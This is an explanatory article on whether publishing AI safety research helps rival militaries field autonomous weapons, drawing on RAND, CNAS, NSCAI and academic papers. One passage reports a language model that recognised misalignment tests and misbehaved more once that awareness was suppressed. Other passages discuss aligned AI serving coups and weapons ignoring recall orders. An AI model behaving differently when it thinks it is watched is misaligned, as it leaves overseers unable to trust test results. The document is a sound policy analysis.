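# Whether publishing AI alignment and reliability research strengthens adversary militaries

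## The research, the weapons and the route between them

AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people set for them, work dependably and stay under human control. Universities and AI companies publish most of it openly, so a rival state's weapons engineers can read it too. People therefore disagree about whether open publication makes it easier for states that take little care over accidents to field autonomous weapons, and whether that danger outweighs the benefit of rivals having safer machines. Fielding a weapon means putting it into operational service, as opposed to developing or testing it.

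Who counts as the "adversary" depends on who is publishing. Most public writing on the question is American, and the adversary in it is usually China or Russia, sometimes Pakistan. Chinese universities also publish safety research, and an official in Beijing could ask whether the Pentagon will use it.

### What the research tries to achieve

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or operators intend, which is different from making it competent. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Making it more capable may only make it better at finding those wrong targets. Such a fault can stay hidden in testing. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay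 at the right-hand end, and the agent reached the coin every time. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A drone could fail in the same way if every enemy vehicle in its training images stood in a row. It would pass its trials and then attack a line of parked bulldozers. Alignment in this sense doesn't require the goal to be good, so a weapon that carries out a massacre its commander ordered counts as aligned.

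Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly in the conditions where it is used. A system can be unreliable even when it has the right goal. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an incoming Scud missile because of a timing error in its software, and 28 American soldiers died.

Robustness means keeping performance when inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. A drone lacks robustness if it mistakes an armoured vehicle for a civilian lorry because the crew has painted a misleading pattern on the roof. Such errors can also happen without enemy deception. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Engineers call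 a model brittle when its performance drops quickly outside the conditions of its training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant.

Controllability is the operators' ability to direct, limit, correct and stop a system. A commander who recalls a swarm of drones because a ceasefire has begun needs every drone to break off. Some may have lost radio contact and will never receive the order, so each drone also needs a built-in rule for when to stop, such as a time limit. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) similarly requires that a weapon end its attack, or get further input from an operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended.

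Interpretability is the study of a model's internals to work out why it behaves as it does. Engineers can read conventional software rule by rule, but a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, learns from data, and its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numerical parameters that nobody wrote by hand. If a drone picks out the right tank on the test range, interpretability research might show whether the model is responding to the shape of the turret or to the sand behind it. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. That standard is looser than explaining behaviour from a model's internals, and good record-keeping can partly meet it.

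Armed forces want these properties for their own reasons. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells American national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source technology for their missions and to make sure that the systems they field are robust, steerable and controllable. Safety research is dual use, meaning that it can serve both protective or civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. Weapons are only one harmful use. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods also give censors a toolkit, but it rejects a halt to the research, partly because badly aligned systems already harm people.

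### Autonomous weapons and two kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes in full, is similar and explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no approval to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

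The line between autonomous weapons and those whose targets a person chooses is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to strike a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the commander still chose the targets. Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends on policy. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in service an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. If its users stopped requiring that decision, the Altius would become an autonomous weapon without any new components.

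Simple autonomy is decades old. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, seeks out radar emissions and destroys their source. Weapons that recognise targets with modern AI are newer, and accounts of them conflict. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). Just Security reports that the V2U can select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is more cautious about the V2U. It says that Russia has come closest to full autonomy on board a drone, but that nobody has fielded it yet.

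No treaty specifically covers these weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in Geneva in November, opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will draft a text during 2027 and 2028, and states have put off deciding whether it will be binding.

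Armed forces use two quite different kinds of AI, and safety research is relevant to each in different ways. The first is a small perception model on board a weapon, which identifies an object in camera or heat-sensor images, for example as a "tank" or "tractor", and tracks it. The model has to run on a light, low-power processor, often while the enemy is jamming the radio link. It typically fails by misidentifying objects, so research on robustness and testing matters most for it.

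Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text and usually run on servers far from the fighting. Armed forces want to use them to analyse intelligence, plan operations and advise commanders. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list military systems publicly documented between 2019 and 2024, including Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Both had reached the demonstration stage. A language model can invent a fact, misread an instruction or pursue a goal that nobody set. Much alignment research deals with these faults. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

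The two kinds are easy to confuse because both are called AI, but a paper on making a chatbot follow instructions offers little to an engineer whose drone mistakes tractors for tanks. Some work on one does carry over to the other, and much military software fits neither description. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on the individual drone from the software that directs the whole force, such as Ukraine's Delta system, which combines drone video, satellite images and other reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Such software need not contain a language model. CSIS argues that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover this software once it can choose targets by itself.

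### From a paper to a fielded weapon

"Publishing" can mean the release of several different things, and they save a reader different amounts of work:

- An idea, such as the thought that human ratings could train a model. It may fit in a sentence, and nobody can take it back.
- A paper, which sets out the method and the results, and often the attempts that failed.
- Code, which lets others run the method without rebuilding it from the description.
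- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever downloads them has a working system and can train it further for another purpose.
- A test suite, a collection of inputs and scoring rules that shows where a system fails. It exposes faults and leaves the repair to the developer.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military uses of modern AI is unusually small. Moving from one to the other still takes several steps. Suppose a university group publishes a method that stops painted patterns from fooling an image-recognition model, and a rival's weapons laboratory becomes interested in it.

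Reading the paper is easy, but the laboratory must then reproduce the result on its own machines. Papers leave out many details that this requires, such as which settings were fragile, how the researchers cleaned their data, and what to do when training stalls. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot get from documents alone. Released code shortens the work of reproduction, and released weights can remove most of it.

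The next step is to adapt the model. The university group probably worked with ordinary daylight photographs, while the weapon uses grainy heat images taken from a moving drone. The laboratory has to shrink the model to fit the drone's processor and retrain it on pictures of the vehicles the drone is expected to encounter. A civilian publication is unlikely to supply those pictures.

The next step is to test whether the weapon works. The 2023 American directive calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, which here would mean an opponent who repaints its equipment. Test results can still mislead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that repeated tuning for one test environment can make a weapon worse in others, including ones its training data covered. A model that engineers have validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics.

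People who did not build the weapon decide whether to approve it. In the United States, under the same directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The rule exempts some weapons, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review, so even a borrowed improvement in robustness might trigger one. These rules may loosen. The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing.

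The last step is use. Crews train with the weapon, commanders decide how far to rely on it, and combat reveals faults that testing did not. Forces differ in whether anyone reports those faults and whether the engineers hear of them.

That variation comes from safety culture, meaning an organisation's habits of testing, reporting faults and holding back systems it does not trust. A force with a strong safety culture may spend years testing a weapon that uses a published technique, while a force with a weak one can skip most of the trials and field the weapon with whatever reliability the technique provides. Written rules are poor evidence of a force's safety culture, since commanders can follow them grudgingly or grant exceptions. Either side can be careless. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of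 imperfect alignment."

### A stronger rival and more accidents

Two separate harms are at issue. One is that a rival becomes stronger, with weapons that find and destroy the targets its commanders choose. This damage is intentional and falls on whoever the rival is fighting.

The other is more accidents, in which weapons do things that no commander wanted. These can hurt anyone, including the force that owns the weapon and its allies. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. An accident can also cause accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or an unauthorised act starts or widens a conflict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises soldiers to. Both sides then have casualties, though neither government decided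 to fight.

A single technique can reduce accidents and also strengthen a rival's military. The method that defeats painted camouflage would make a rival's drones less likely to hit a farmer's tractor and more likely to hit the tanks of the country where the method was invented. Preventing accidents is therefore a reason to publish the method, while the military risk is a reason to keep it secret. Governments faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Better reliability may also persuade a state to field weapons it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and a large number of safer weapons may cause more accidents than a few unreliable ones.

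People tend to take one of three positions on this question. Some hold that unreliability keeps incautious states from fielding autonomous weapons, and that publishing ways to fix it removes that restraint. Others expect rivals to field the weapons regardless and would rather face ones that work as intended, since a malfunction can start a war that neither side chose. A third group thinks the answer depends on the technique, and would publish what mainly prevents accidents but withhold what mainly makes weapons more effective.

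## The view that publishing helps adversaries field weapons

People who think open publication is dangerous start from the idea that commanders avoid weapons they cannot predict. A drone that might turn on its own infantry worries even a general who cares nothing for foreign civilians. If faults like that keep autonomous weapons in the laboratory, researchers who publish a cure help to bring them out. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

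1. Unreliability limits what armed forces will field. Some weapons that a state could build stay out of service because they miss, hit friendly troops or ignore a recall.
2. Published research eases that limit for a rival. Its engineers can read and use the work, and would have taken longer to get there without it.
3. The publishing country would have had the method anyway. Its own forces gain little from publication, so the main effect is to help the rival catch up.
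4. When a careless state fields more weapons, total harm rises. The extra weapons do more damage, by accident and on purpose, than the better reliability prevents.

Someone with enough access could check the claims about what keeps weapons out of service and what a rival does with published research by finding out why armies shelve weapons and what their engineers read. The claim that the publishing country would have had the method anyway is harder to check, because it depends on what would have happened if the work had stayed secret. That claim is most plausible for research inside a government laboratory. A university group that could not publish might never do the work, or might have no way of passing it to the Pentagon.

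That premise rests on the idea that security depends on the gap between rivals as well as on what each can do. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, applies this idea to AI in general, arguing that China becomes more able to threaten the United States as the gap between them narrows.

The claim about total harm is partly a value judgement, because whether a stronger PLA counts as harm depends on whose security one has in mind. The number of accidents a larger arsenal causes is a factual question. The argument works only if all four premises are true. For example, if a rival would field its weapons regardless of their faults, then publication does not cause it to field them.

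### Seatbelts and brakes

Much of the case appears in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation that often works for the US government. It discusses whether American experts should cooperate with Chinese ones on AI safety, not publishing as such, but it identifies the risk that safety techniques can also make AI more capable. The same risk arises when Chinese engineers read a paper, though an American explaining it to them could also pass on tacit knowledge that the paper leaves out.

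RAND's plainest example is RLHF, because the procedure works the same way whatever the human raters value. They could reward freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. Chinese practice supports this. According to *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. These rules serve censorship, but a military laboratory could use similar training to make a planning assistant follow its officers' instructions.

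Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a more general reason to expect this. Someone who wants to misuse an AI system needs it to carry out a plan, and a system that doesn't pursue its operator's goals will not do so reliably. Alignment techniques provide the predictability that misuse requires, and a malevolent government could force engineers to apply them. The paper is mainly about hypothetical AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and it suggests only that a milder version of this trade-off might exist today. But the researchers who developed constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a language model replaces the human raters, acknowledged the problem in 2022, writing that the technique makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

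A safety test can also become a training tool. RAND's example is an evaluation of how well a model helps with offensive cyber operations. The evaluators need a set of hacking tasks and a way to tell success from failure, and a developer can use both to train a model to succeed at the tasks.

The effect of interpretability research is less direct. RAND reports that discoveries about how networks work internally have, in a few cases, inspired changes to the basic components of AI systems. The new systems are more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips because of export controls. These cases show that safety research can help a rival, but not how much it has helped, because RAND does not say how large the gains were.

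RAND also worries about systems that do become safer. It warns that sharing the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". More dependable AI is more likely to be used in important civilian and military roles, which could make China a stronger competitor or lead to an accident large enough to have effects beyond its borders. Sharing could also lead the PLA to use slightly safer but still unreliable AI where a mistake might start a crisis.

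This last possibility is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. Suppose a military keeps a drone in the laboratory because it attacks the wrong vehicle one time in five. Once an improved version errs only one time in fifty, the military sends large numbers of them to a disputed border. The improvement would then have created a new danger. Taking more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer is called risk compensation, and American officials feared something similar when they decided not to share permissive action links with Pakistan.

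RAND judges that the United States is clearly ahead of China in technical safety research, and argues that keeping a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. It accepts that there is truth in the objection that China's own highly skilled AI researchers will discover most of the same things sooner or later, and that secrecy may only delay them.

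The reply works better for some systems than for others. Developers replace their best language models every few months, so a technique that reaches a rival six months late may miss a whole generation of models. The same delay would matter little to an army that takes years to test and buy a weapon. It would matter more to an army that skips most of the trials, which is the kind the argument is about.

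RAND considers it safer for American experts to avoid technical matters in talks with Chinese experts and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, though it concedes that even some of these could have the seatbelt effect.

### Trust as the limit on military AI

Unreliability can hold armed forces back only if they are unwilling to use systems they distrust. In March 2026 CNAS argued that trust will increasingly be the main constraint on military use of the most advanced models. In its account, models have until now not been capable enough to plan an operation or analyse messy intelligence reliably. As they improve, the harder question is whether a commander can trust them to pursue the right goal.

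Organisations restrict AI systems they do not fully trust. A system that analyses intelligence has access to only part of the data, one that helps to plan operations has no authority to carry them out, and one that assists with cyber operations works in a sealed-off environment under human supervision. These restrictions make the systems less useful, and the loss grows as the models become more capable. A military that was confident in a model's alignment could connect it to its command systems and give it more freedom to act.

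That confidence is hard to get, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. CNAS cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In some tests for misalignment, the model indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model became more likely to misbehave. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how such a model would behave in a war.

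CNAS concludes that the "decisive edge" will go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on. It also notes that the PLA has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. Someone worried about publication could infer that a published method for making these models reliable would give the PLA the same edge.

The CNAS paper does not draw that conclusion or argue against publishing. It recommends that Washington spend more on alignment research, because companies competing for market share are likely to neglect it. Some of the money would go through the National Science Foundation, which mostly supports universities, so many of the results would presumably appear in open journals.

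Their argument is also a forecast about large, general-purpose models, so it is little help in explaining what keeps militaries from fielding a drone's small perception model. The Pentagon has said it is willing to accept imperfect alignment, which suggests that an army in a hurry may field systems before it trusts them.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Some people think that a weapon's obedience is itself the danger, because rulers depend on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Writing for Human Rights Watch (2012), its Washington director, Tom Malinowski, listed leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on their own people. They included the plotters who tried to restore the Soviet Union in 1991, Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. Malinowski warned that autonomous weapons would give a dictator "an army that will never refuse an order".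 Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the same concern, warning that a single leader could in theory control an army of ten million drones.

Soldiers restrain a government even when nobody openly disobeys. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that rulers cannot antagonise their security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population from which those forces come. Machines have no families in the population, so replacing soldiers with them would weaken this restraint.

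Refusal has also mattered between states. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, although procedure required him to report it to his superiors as an attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI can permit that kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons.

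These writers do not blame open publication, but alignment research is what would make a machine obedient. A drone that pursues its own goals would be useless for guarding a ruler. Research on controllability has a similar drawback because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, anyone who can correct a system can also redirect it to a new purpose. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the effects of advanced AI, warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that alignment does not remove the danger, giving the example of a perfectly aligned system that loyally serves someone staging a coup.

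Withholding alignment research would still be an odd remedy. A soldier who refuses to take part in a massacre objects to the massacre, whereas a misaligned drone disobeys for reasons unrelated to the morality of the order and might just as easily fire on a crowd its commander wanted to spare. Human refusal is not dependable either. Malinowski accepts that governments can also "program" soldiers to commit terrible crimes, and Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges objections to these weapons that rest on human understanding and compassion.

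Another answer is to build machines that can refuse orders. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a future robot should refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers adopt rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and not help with coups. Getting a machine to refuse the right orders, and only those, is an alignment problem, so this answer requires more of the research that proponents of the argument would keep secret. It would also do little to restrain a ruler who controls the training, because, as Malinowski observed, an unscrupulous government could switch the machine's ethics off.

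The claim that unreliability limits fielding may be especially weak when applied to repression. If it holds, a ruler whose machines were erratic might have to keep relying on soldiers. Malinowski imagined drones that fire automatically on any group of more than five people. Such a weapon only has to detect and count people, and a ruler willing to use it is unlikely to be troubled by its mistakes.

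### Weaknesses in a rival's weapons

A narrower military concern is that publishing robustness research could help a rival correct flaws that its opponents exploit. For example, a painted pattern that fools the rival's drones is a cheap defence against them, but it may stop working once someone publishes a fix.

Open advocates of keeping a rival's AI fragile are hard to find, perhaps because announcing the plan would undermine it. The closest proposal comes from CNAS (2026), which recommended in a separate report on Chinese AI that the US Department of Energy set up a classified programme to attack advanced Chinese systems and find out how they fail, a practice known as adversarial testing. CNAS also recommended public risk assessments and cybersecurity alerts, so the main purpose appears to be defensive. But the programme would also give the US government a private list of weaknesses, which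 would lose value as Chinese systems became more robust.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less worried about robustness research than about other safety research. They suggest that it may have no direct path to catastrophic misuse, because it makes a system's behaviour more stable without changing its goals. This is little reassurance about weapons, because a targeting model's goal is already to find targets, and its opponents want its behaviour to be unstable.

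Even so, publishing a general method probably gives away little. A weakness that an army exploits in battle is unlikely to stay secret. After painted tanks survive an attack, the other side has good reason to look for the cause and retrain its model on pictures of the new pattern. A university paper on robustness also doesn't reveal which pattern defeats a particular drone. A list of specific faults in weapons already in service would be more damaging, but academic researchers rarely have one.

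Keeping the method secret also has drawbacks. If both sides have built on similar image-recognition research, their weapons may share the weakness, and allies who never learn of the fix remain at risk, as do civilians.

International standards for validating military AI would avoid some of this conflict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call for them in a 2025 paper, partly because such systems are vulnerable to adversaries. Under their proposal, each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so states could agree on how robust a weapon should be without telling one another where theirs fail.

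### Wars that cost less to start

Even weapons that never malfunctioned could make the world more dangerous. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. Governments hesitate to send soldiers abroad because they have to answer at home for those who die, and fewer of their soldiers die if machines do the fighting. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, similarly predicts that the public will be unlikely to protest to bring "our machines" home.

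The 2024 paper makes a deliberately optimistic assumption that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do, so its argument doesn't depend on accidents. More frequent wars can raise total deaths even if each war kills fewer people. If machines halved the deaths in each war but wars became three times as common, total deaths would increase by half.

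The consequences depend on the relative strength of the two sides. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home. The weaker side, unable to deter the invader by inflicting casualties, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Between powers of similar strength, the authors expect more small clashes, any of which could escalate. Fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses, making it easier to hide war crimes from the public and even from a country's own leaders.

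The 2025 paper adds that the danger can begin before anyone fields the weapons. Governments find it hard to judge how good military AI will be, so they may overestimate it for fear of investing too little, and their rivals may do the same in response. Governments also need real combat to find out whether the weapons work, which gives them a reason to seek a conflict.

On this account, the effect gets worse as weapons improve, because a more capable weapon is a better substitute for a soldier. Better engineering therefore cannot solve the problem. This considerably strengthens the case against publication, since someone could grant that published research prevents accidents and still regret that it made the weapons good enough to use.

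The argument remains a prediction. In 2024 the authors judged that autonomous weapons were not yet central to any country's defence, so there was little experience to test the prediction against. Cheaper fighting also helps a country defend itself, and a strong defence may deter an attack. The authors concede that fully autonomous weapons could become necessary if an aggressive power refused all limits and developed ones that only similar weapons could counter.

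Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless oppose restrictions on AI research. They think it is too late to keep machine-learning methods from spreading, because the code and the expertise are already available worldwide. Blocking chip exports would not help much either. The American company Shield AI lists a requirement of 100 trillion operations per second for its V-Bat drone's onboard computer, and the 2023 threshold for US export controls was 48 times as high. Restrictions on people can backfire. During the early Cold War the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's rocket programme.

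They think the effectiveness and spread of autonomous weapons will depend most on the quality and scope of military training data. If they are right, a lack of published methods is not a rival's main obstacle, and the argument that publishing helps rivals field weapons is weaker than it looks. They would rather secure the data and the trained weapons models, and keep states from sending machines into combat without soldiers alongside them, so that going to war still puts a government's own people at risk.

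## The view that safety knowledge should spread to rivals

People who want safety knowledge to spread worry about the same careless states, but they focus on what happens when those states' weapons malfunction. A drone that attacks its own infantry mainly harms its owner, but one that fires across a border can start a war, and the country it hits had no say in how well it was built. Helping a rival keep control of its weapons may therefore protect the country that shares the knowledge.

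In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise the US government, warned that the United States cannot assume other countries will test their autonomous weapons well enough to make them behave as intended. The warning appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report. A conflict could escalate because a weapon fails, because two sides' weapons interact in untested ways, or because a person or machine misreads a signal. AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves less time to de-escalate. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) likewise treats the limits of machine learning as a possible cause of unintended wars.

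### An accidental attack at sea

Suppose that China and the United States are in a standoff over a reef in the South China Sea, and each has sent armed, uncrewed boats to patrol it. American jamming keeps cutting the Chinese boats' radio links, so the Chinese navy has set them to return fire without waiting for an operator. One night the crew of an American patrol boat fires a flare to get a better look at a fishing vessel. An accident could then develop as follows:

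1. A Chinese boat's perception model, which learned mostly from daytime exercises, classifies the flare as a missile launch. The boat fires on the American crew and kills two sailors.
2. An operator on shore notices the mistake and orders the boat to stop. The order doesn't get through the jamming, and the boat keeps firing.
3. The captain of a nearby American destroyer sees a Chinese attack and cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. The destroyer sinks the boat and fires on a crewed Chinese ship that seems to be directing it.
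4. Beijing learns that Chinese sailors are dead hours before its engineers can explain the first shot. If it says that the boat malfunctioned, Washington has little reason to believe it.
5. Both governments now face public anger over their dead, and both navies want permission to shoot first next time.

Safety research could interrupt this sequence at several points. A more robust perception model might have recognised the flare. A rule that made the boat hold its fire whenever it lost contact would have prevented the shooting or cut it short. Trustworthy records of what the boat detected and what orders it received might have helped Beijing show that the attack was a mistake. NSCAI proposed research on such records, though to check whether states were obeying future treaties.

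Only Chinese engineers could make these improvements, because the boat is Chinese, but US Navy sailors would benefit from them. China would be in the same position if an American boat mistook a Chinese flare for a missile. Each side therefore has an interest in the other controlling its own weapons well, even if they agree about nothing else.

A direct line between the Chinese and American governments could also limit the damage once fighting had started. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that the two countries should try both to make military crises involving AI less likely and to reduce the harm from those that still happen.

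But the shared interest has limits. A state may welcome weapon failures that hurt only its rival. A government may even benefit from seeming to have imperfect control of its forces, because others will then be more cautious around it.

Another difficulty is that a rival navy chooses which safety techniques to use. It would probably welcome a better perception model, which would also help its boats find American targets. It might reject the rule about holding fire, because the rule would let an enemy disarm the boats by jamming them. Publication may therefore mainly spread the safety techniques that also make weapons more effective, while those that only prevent accidents go unused.

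Greater reliability could also make the remaining accidents easier to mistake for deliberate attacks. The less often Chinese boats were known to malfunction, the more reason the American captain would have to assume that someone had ordered the attack. Supporters of sharing can reply that there would be fewer accidents to misread.

### A permissive action link for AI

Some supporters want to copy the permissive action link, a coded lock from the Cold War, because it makes a nuclear weapon safer without making it more destructive. In 2020 Jason Matheny, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), of which he was also a member, made a more detailed proposal in 2021.

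NSCAI recommended that the US Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on how to stop unauthorised people from using advanced autonomous weapons or reprogramming their important settings. It added that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China, and perhaps other countries, "if appropriate". The aim was to keep such weapons from spreading and their owners from losing control of them.

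A weapon with this kind of lock might need a code from headquarters before it could attack, and it might reject any software update without a valid digital signature. A militia that stole the weapon would find it hard to use. But the lock would not have prevented the accident at the reef, because the Chinese navy had itself activated the boat and nobody had tampered with the software.

Other NSCAI proposals fit such accidents better. The commission suggested that the United States, Russia and China build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent automated escalation in certain situations unless a human intervened. It also proposed an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave when they meet, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

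In an endnote, the commission questioned its own analogy, saying it was unclear whether AI has any equivalent of a permissive action link. Such a technology would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the system much better at fighting. If someone developed one, the commission wanted the United States to decide case by case whether to cooperate.

NSCAI had in mind sharing selected methods with selected governments, which would let Washington hold back anything that looked too useful in combat. Researchers who publish a paper cannot control who reads it, so the proposal is far from a recommendation that they publish all their safety work. It does show that a commission concerned with keeping America's military advantage saw some value in helping Russia and China control their weapons.

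NSCAI closed in October 2021 without revising the recommendation. Matheny became president of RAND in 2022. RAND's 2025 commentary, which warns about "seatbelts and brakes", is much more cautious about giving China technical help, but it presents its authors' views and is not evidence that Matheny has changed his position.

### Other reasons to share

Many supporters believe that rivals will field autonomous weapons whether or not the weapons are safe. NSCAI expected success in battle to depend increasingly on AI, which would pressure governments to field new systems before testing them properly. It noted that Russia had used unmanned ground vehicles in Syria although they performed poorly, and that the Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. If rivals will field these weapons anyway, keeping safety research secret won't reduce their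 number and will make each of them more dangerous.

These examples are fairly weak evidence. The Russian vehicles had only limited autonomy, and an advertisement doesn't show that any army has used the Blowfish the way Ziyan describes. NSCAI also pointed out that neither Russia nor China had published an equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it acknowledged that they might have secret procedures.

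The more serious objection is risk compensation, in which making weapons more reliable leads a military to use more of them. A navy willing to send five unreliable boats to the reef might send fifty reliable ones. So evidence that a rival tolerates some bad weapons doesn't show whether it would field more if they were better.

Another argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes in safety methods. In 2018 the computer scientists Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against manipulated images. They defeated six completely and a seventh in part, although all nine had passed peer review. If a military laboratory had developed one of those defences in secret, fewer people would have looked for the flaw, and soldiers might have relied on protection that did not work. The publishing country's own forces face the same risk, so they also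 gain from open review.

Open review also lets a rival read the corrections. Its engineers learn which defences have failed and can concentrate on the ones that survived, without paying for the testing. A government could instead ask researchers with security clearances to attack its methods in private. That would catch some errors, but a small group is likely to miss more than the whole research community would.

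Contact with a rival can also provide information about it. At an event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue helps Washington see where China is going with AI, where it is succeeding and where it is failing (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Without dialogue, she said, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

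Talks can also reveal a rival's fears. Before the American and Chinese governments met in September 2026, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint.

Chu's reasoning could make the talks less useful, though. Chinese officials who expect Americans to exploit what they learn have good reason to say little, and they can use the same meetings to look for American weaknesses. Chu's reasoning also supports dialogue better than publication, because American officials can ask questions in a meeting, while American researchers may never find out who in the PLA read a paper or how they used it.

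### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not announced any transfer of safety techniques.

The United States and China had tried official talks before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and says the talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations with the United States, whereas American officials were more interested in managing the risks of AI.

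Later in 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NSCAI had urged Washington in 2021 to seek this commitment from Russia and China. The commission accepted that nobody could verify such a promise, but thought the promise could still help, because a country has less reason to automate its nuclear launches if it is confident that its rivals are not automating theirs.

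The United States had worked on the statement with China for a couple of years. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers it a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but would not call the statement an agreement.

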